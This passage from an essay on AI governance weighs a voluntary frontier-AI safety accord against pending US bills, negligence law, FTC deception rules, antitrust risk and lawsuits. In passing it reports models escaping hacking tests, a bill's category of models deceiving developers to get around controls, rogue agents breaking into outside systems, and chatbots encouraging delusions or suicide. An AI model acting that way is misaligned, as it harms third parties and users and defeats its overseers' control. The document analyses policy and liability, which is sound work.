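The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the accord. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original version with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report critical safety incidents to a new official, who would also have licensed the auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Licensing addresses a weakness in the accord's third layer, because an auditor that could lose its licence has a reason not to be too lenient with its client.

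What companies must report depends on how the bill defines a "critical safety incident." The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds in the July version: access to or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. An escape during a hacking test would probably count as loss of control, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting it could argue that the model had only followed its instructions on a badly configured network. Under the accord, the company wouldn't have to report the escape to anyone outside.

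Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that bars companies from releasing advanced models without approval. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the practical difference between cooperation and regulation is now smaller than either side suggests in its speeches.

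The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Jacobs wrote it with Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and it is the only one with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before even internal use. Testing this early matters because a model can cause trouble long before customers see it. Jacobs says companies would face civil penalties for violations. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

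The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, powers that have no equivalent in the accord's four layers. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of that work, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because someone would have to measure the growth in capabilities and decide how much is too much.

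None of the three bills replaces the accord's first two layers. A company would still need engineers who watch its models and a team that checks the engineers' work. The bills mainly add a step after a check finds a problem, when someone outside the company hears about it and can act.

### Slow laws and bad laws

Congress's record supports the complaint that law moves slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had three more with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still pressing their leaders to schedule a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

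Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. At METR's rate of doubling, models could by then complete tasks 32 times longer. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which covers the worst cases.

Amodei agrees that legislation "moves very slowly" and concludes that Congress should start now, which is the better conclusion for anyone who expects to need a law eventually. Congress can also move quickly when it wants to. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the Act's sponsors took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill.

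The White House's Super Intelligence Task Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. This sets a date for the accord's third layer, which had none. If the companies comply, they will have auditors well over a year before the SAFE AI Act could have required anything similar, which could give the accord's supporters a better example of speed.

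A law can also lock in the wrong standard. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act, called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the provision overriding state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws alone, so this criticism had an effect, but a later compromise could easily bring the problem back.

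Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, thinks that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he supported the FRONTIER Act because, he said, competing verifiers could keep up with the technology. But competition among auditors can also be dangerous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for the credit rating agency that would grade their mortgage securities highest. Licensing verifiers helps only if the regulator is willing to revoke their licences.

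That requires a capable regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July version for using a single line of its definitions to create the official responsible for nearly everything, and for giving that official 180 days to write the main regulations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that mandatory testing binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to test each new model. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the tests faster and more independently than private assessors. A regulator that couldn't keep up would either delay every release or approve models it hadn't properly examined, and approving them would be worse than admitting that nobody had checked them.

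### Whether rules would favour large firms

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Anthropic might well gain from rules that burden start-ups, but a company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad. Amodei's reasons have to be judged on their merits, and Schiff and Jacobs don't sell AI models.

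Legislators usually answer this objection by exempting small companies. ArcaMax reported that the Great American AI Act's main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which would spare nearly every start-up. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, for example, could stay exempt until it had finished its only product. A threshold based on what a model can do, or on what the company spends to train it, would fit the risk better, though officials would have to keep updating it.

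Of the three approaches, licensing is the most likely to protect established firms, because a new competitor would need permission before it could earn anything from an advanced model. Public incident reports would cost a newcomer very little. Someone who takes Sacks's warning seriously therefore has reason to prefer some of these rules to others, but little reason to oppose them all.

### What record would change minds

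The absence of a disaster won't settle whether voluntary oversight is enough. If such oversight left a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of five years without one (0.98 to the fifth power), and its supporters would reasonably feel vindicated. Smaller failures happen more often, so they are a better guide.

Supporters of binding rules should take the accord more seriously if all five signatories that build frontier models name their auditors by the December deadline, publish at least a summary of each audit, and fix faults within a period announced in advance. The most persuasive evidence would be a board committee delaying a valuable release because of an audit finding, since no company would do that for show.

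Supporters of cooperation should reconsider if a signatory misses the deadline, keeps releasing models and suffers no consequence. They should also worry if a victim or an employee reveals the next serious break-in, since their case relies on companies disclosing their own mistakes. A second episode like the one reported at OpenAI, with the four layers in place and managers still ignoring warnings, would be worse.

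In September, California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards for AI, according to The News International. The law will provide some evidence about whether binding rules work. If companies that follow it have as many escapes and near misses as before, supporters of a federal law will have to explain why theirs would work better.

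## What the accord can mean in law

Trump called the accord "morally binding", implying that it isn't legally binding, and it almost certainly isn't enforceable as a contract. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave or promised something in return, and the government promised nothing in exchange for the companies' four layers of controls and audits. A member of the public who wanted to enforce the promises would also have to show that the signatories meant to give outsiders that right.

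Courts may enforce a promise even without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out when it was broken. A hospital that chose a developer's model because the developer had signed the accord could try that argument, but requiring the audits in its purchase contract would have protected it better. Federal agencies could also require the audits in their contracts, which would bind any company that wanted to sell to them.

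A promise that nobody can enforce directly can still be useful evidence in another kind of case. This matters because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued two weeks before the signing that product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, should discipline AI companies.

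### How a negligence claim works

Negligence is legal liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person or company would take in the same position. Suppose that a model escapes from a hacking test because of a wrong firewall setting, gets into a software supplier's server and wipes its order records. The supplier would have to prove four things:

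- **Duty.** The developer owed the supplier reasonable care. People whose activities create a risk of physical harm normally owe this duty to anyone they might foreseeably hurt, but courts are less generous when the harm is to data or income.
- **Breach.** The developer didn't take reasonable care, perhaps because nobody checked the firewall before the test.
- **Causation.** A check would probably have prevented the escape, and the loss was a foreseeable kind of result.
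- **Damage.** The supplier suffered a loss that the law compensates. A break-in that harmed nothing might be alarming but wouldn't support a claim.

The accord is most relevant to breach. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts consider the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. A developer that has signed a document about models hacking "in unintended ways" would struggle to argue that it never foresaw the risk, or that an outside audit it had promised was an unreasonable burden.

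No court has yet ruled on what the accord means for reasonable care, and few people have publicly linked the two. Sacks came fairly close when he said, in The News International's paraphrase, that "security laws would punish companies for neglecting the issues". The paraphrase doesn't show whether he mentioned negligence or the accord's standards. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance staff, made the argument more clearly before the accord, warning that claimants may cite a company's "aspirational public statements" as evidence of the standard of care, or recast them as a "self-imposed duty" that the company failed to meet.

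Courts have recognised that a voluntary precaution can create a legal duty when people rely on it. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had kept a watchman at a road crossing although no law required one. A passenger in a truck knew about the watchman, got no warning, and was hurt when a train hit the truck. The railway was liable because it had led people to rely on a precaution and then dropped it without telling them. A supplier that had never heard of the accord couldn't claim to have relied on it, but could still cite it as evidence of what a sensible developer does.

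Developers can use the accord too. A company with all four layers in place could tell a jury that it had followed a standard that the president and its main competitors endorsed. How much that would help depends on the weight courts give to industry practice.

### Tugboats without radios

The leading American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter. The captains towing the barges missed the forecasts because neither had a working radio.

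Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable. A radio was cheap and would have saved the barges. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do, but he said a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts "must in the end say what is required."

Under this rule, a developer that skipped its outside audit while its four main rivals had theirs would look careless, though it could still try to show that it had something better. A developer that had every layer in place could still lose if the layers were plainly inadequate, as a judge might well find if the auditor only read the company's own incident reports.

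If outside audits became normal among frontier developers, a claimant could also cite them as industry practice against companies that didn't sign the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. Courts mostly judge doctors by what competent doctors do, partly because juries find it hard to second-guess them. AI companies could ask for similar treatment, but their practices are newer and much less settled than those of doctors.

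### When a precaution is worth its cost

Hand gave a method for deciding what care requires in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk with a cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

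B < P × L.

Suppose a developer could isolate its test machines from the internet for $2 million a year. Without the isolation, there is a 1% chance each year of an escape that costs other people $500 million, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. The isolation costs less than that, so a sensible developer would pay for it, and one that didn't would be negligent if the escape happened.

If the chance of an escape is only 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $500,000. The developer could then decline to spend the $2 million without being negligent, even if an escape happened and cost someone $500 million. The expected loss equals the $2 million when the probability is 0.4%.

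The first calculation assumes that isolation removes the whole risk. If isolation only reduced the chance from 1% to 0.7%, it would prevent an expected loss of $1.5 million a year and wouldn't be worth $2 million. A claimant therefore has to show how much a precaution would have reduced the risk, as well as how bad the accident was.

Judges rarely ask juries to do this arithmetic, and nobody can measure the probability of a model's escape to a tenth of a percentage point. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 1%, and that difference is enough to change the result. But the break-ins in the summer of 2026 make a very low estimate hard to defend. They also strengthen the case for cheap precautions, such as checking a firewall, which Hand's test would justify on almost any estimate.

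### Obstacles for victims

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes an "implicit liability wall" that has long protected software developers, because most liability law deals with harm in the physical world and lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for writing software. The accord might weaken that protection slightly by making the standard easier to define, since it at least lists some things that careful developers do.

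Causation would still be hard to prove, even though missing an audit could clearly breach the accord. If the developer in the firewall example had never hired an auditor, the supplier would have to show that an auditor would probably have found the wrong setting, that the company would have fixed it, and that the fix would have kept the model from getting out. An audit two months before someone changed the setting would have made no difference.

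Most of the evidence is also inside the company. "Victims can't prove what they can't see," the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a summary of its model bill. A claimant can use the court's powers to demand internal documents, but usually only after filing a case that is plausible without them. The accord could help because internal teams and auditors write reports. After a 2019 data breach, a federal court made Capital One hand over a security firm's report that the bank had tried to keep confidential through its lawyers. A report that identified a fault the company then left unfixed for months would be some of the best evidence a claimant could have.

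Developers also have less incentive to take care when harm is hard to prove. In the first calculation above, the developer should spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. But if victims could prove their case only one time in five, the developer would expect to pay just $1 million a year in damages. A company that cared only about money would then skip the precaution, even though its benefit to society would exceed its cost.

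Another problem is that American courts usually don't let people recover financial losses for negligence unless they also suffered an injury or damage to their property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for the customers they had lost. California's Supreme Court rejected those claims in 2019 because the leak hadn't injured the owners or damaged their property. If an escaped model shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops could lose sales and be in the same position. The network's owner would have a stronger claim, particularly if the model had destroyed the owner's data, but states differ on whether data counts as property for this purpose.

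The companies that use a model may have signed away their rights as well. The Future of Life Institute says that frontier developers use contracts to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller businesses. Such terms can't bind a stranger like the supplier in the example, but the developer might still blame whoever was running the agent. If a customer's agent ignores its instructions and breaks into a third company's systems, the customer can say that it never asked for that, and the developer can say that it didn't control the agent. According to Stanciuc, experts doubt that current US law covers rogue agents. The main federal computer-crime law is hard to apply to them because it generally requires that someone gained access intentionally.

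Critics told The News International that the laws Sacks relies on apply only after the damage is done. That is true of any lawsuit, although the fear of being sued can make a company careful beforehand. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability protects least against the largest disasters, which worry many safety researchers most.

One alternative is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute wants this for catastrophic harm from frontier AI and compares developing it to blasting or storing explosives. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* weighs negligence against regimes of this kind. The European Union has chosen a version of strict liability for defective products. Its new rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software and let a court presume a product was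 defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence. They would help with the problem of proof, but they don't compensate purely financial losses either.

### Broken promises as deception

Consumer-protection law avoids several of these difficulties because it prohibits misleading people and doesn't require the government to prove that a particular victim suffered a loss. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone.

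The FTC has used this law for years to hold technology companies to voluntary promises about privacy. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. No general federal law had required Facebook to make those promises. Facebook settled and accepted an order requiring it to be honest about privacy. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that the company had broken the order, Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty.

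The case also shows how slow the process is. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. The large penalties come when a company breaks an earlier order, and reaching that point took eight years with Facebook.

The accord would be harder to use than a privacy policy. "Robust internal controls" is vague enough that a court might treat it as ordinary boasting. The accord also has no deadlines, so a company without an auditor can say it is still looking for one. Breaking a promise isn't necessarily deceptive if the company meant to keep it when it signed.

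A later, more specific statement would be much riskier. If a signatory wrote on its sales page that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls, when the auditor had only read a summary, it would be making a false factual claim about the present that would matter to a bank deciding whether to buy the model. The claim could also mislead investors, a risk Anthropic in particular now has to be careful about because it is selling shares to the public. The law therefore gives companies a reason to say little about their audits.

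The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by countervailing benefits. This test resembles Hand's comparison of costs and risks. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this power against a hotel group over poor data security. The FTC could therefore plausibly use it over poorly isolated AI tests if consumers were among those at risk.

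### The federal investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, the day after the signing, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), so the accord didn't prompt it.

On October 14, the FTC made its first formal requests, sending Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The combination suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened internally,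 which is how it would build a deception case.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If it refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

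Anthropic had warned investors that it was likely to keep attracting disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI received its document demand on the same day as Anthropic. Anthropic also said the investigation could lead to significant costs and design changes to its models.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation extends to METR, the nonprofit evaluator. METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a defendant, because the FTC Act's ban generally doesn't apply to genuine nonprofits, and its records could show what the companies knew. But the accord depends on outside evaluators for its third layer, and some may decide the work isn't worth the trouble if they come to expect 50-page demands.

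The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, apparently the same body as the task force led by Jay Clayton. In October the Force announced that companies across the industry must immediately report incidents and fix their causes. It has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Agencies can ease their own enforcement against a company, but they can't stop a state or a victim from suing it over the incident it reported.

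By early December there was no public sign of charges, a settlement or a decision to close the case. Such investigations often take more than a year. The investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but it gives the signatories a more immediate reason to describe their safeguards accurately than anything in the accord does.

### When rivals meet to set standards

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which creates a separate legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. If five developers privately agreed to delay their next models for safety tests, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back a product, which is close to the kind of agreement the act most clearly forbids.

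Good motives may not protect the accord's parties from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

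Companies can usually set a technical standard together lawfully, since common standards often help customers, but they take a legal risk when they use the standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical pipe had packed a standards meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the plastic pipe maker. A start-up could bring a similar claim over a rule requiring every developer to have an audit that only the largest companies can afford.

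Trump's signature gives the companies little protection from antitrust claims. Oil companies accused of fixing prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about their plan and gone along with it, but in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) the Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity. Congress later passed the Defense Production Act, which protects certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the president. The Act requires a formal procedure that includes the attorney general, and the White House doesn't seem to have followed that procedure for the accord.

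Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press. The suit doesn't challenge the accord, because it was filed before the accord was made.

The subscribers' main difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that parallel behaviour isn't enough and that a complaint must contain facts plausibly suggesting an agreement. Several executives who say publicly that AI is moving too fast could simply share an opinion. The subscribers would also have to show how much worse the alleged slowdown made their chatbots, even though companies have kept releasing new models.

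The accord is a written agreement, but not an agreement to slow down, so the meetings carry more legal risk than the text. Comparing ways to isolate a test machine should be safe, but discussing release dates or prices would give the next group of subscribers who sue a much stronger case.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they describe. Private parties could still sue, but requesting a letter would be an easy way for the signatories to find out what they can safely discuss.

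### Theories in the pending suits

Lawyers are trying several of these ideas at once. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm sues AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what new rules would do while governments argue about them. He earns his living from such cases, but the range of claims now before the courts shows that other lawyers agree.

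xAI, another signatory, is the defendant in *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a case about deepfake images described in Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). The complaint combines negligence with claims about defective design, failure to warn, deceptive business practices and public nuisance, according to the National Law Review.

| Theory | What the claimant has to show | Example of a pending case | How the accord might matter in a future case |
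|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness caused the harm | *St. Clair v. X.AI* | As evidence of reasonable care |
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably unsafe | *St. Clair v. X.AI* | Slightly, if an audit had found the defect |
| Deception | A misleading claim that mattered to customers | Eight states against OpenAI | As a public promise to compare with conduct |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Private suits against OpenAI | As evidence that the company knew the risk |
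| Illegal agreement | Rivals agreed to restrain competition | Subscribers against four companies | Through records of the meetings |

Attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to Tech Policy Press, they also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Because the states are relying on consumer-protection laws, much of the dispute will be about what OpenAI told its users.

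Families who sue over a death have a harder task, because OpenAI can argue that the user's own decision, not the chatbot, was the cause. In the closest case, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead in May 2025, including negligence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Fathom, the group that promotes independent verification, calls precedent on AI liability "relatively thin" and looks instead to suits over social media and data breaches. In the social media cases, claimants argue that the companies chose not to use better precautions that were available.

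California's November 16 suit is the closest to the accord's subject. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court would also examine foreseeability and the adequacy of safeguards in a negligence case, so a ruling could influence how judges treat other escapes.

The accord may be of little use to California, because OpenAI signed it two months after the attack. Federal and Californian rules of evidence generally bar claimants from citing safety measures a company adopted after an accident as proof that it was careless before, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. California could still cite OpenAI's earlier promises, including those from Seoul in 2024. The first claimant with a good chance of using the accord will be someone harmed by a signatory's model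 after September 29, 2026.
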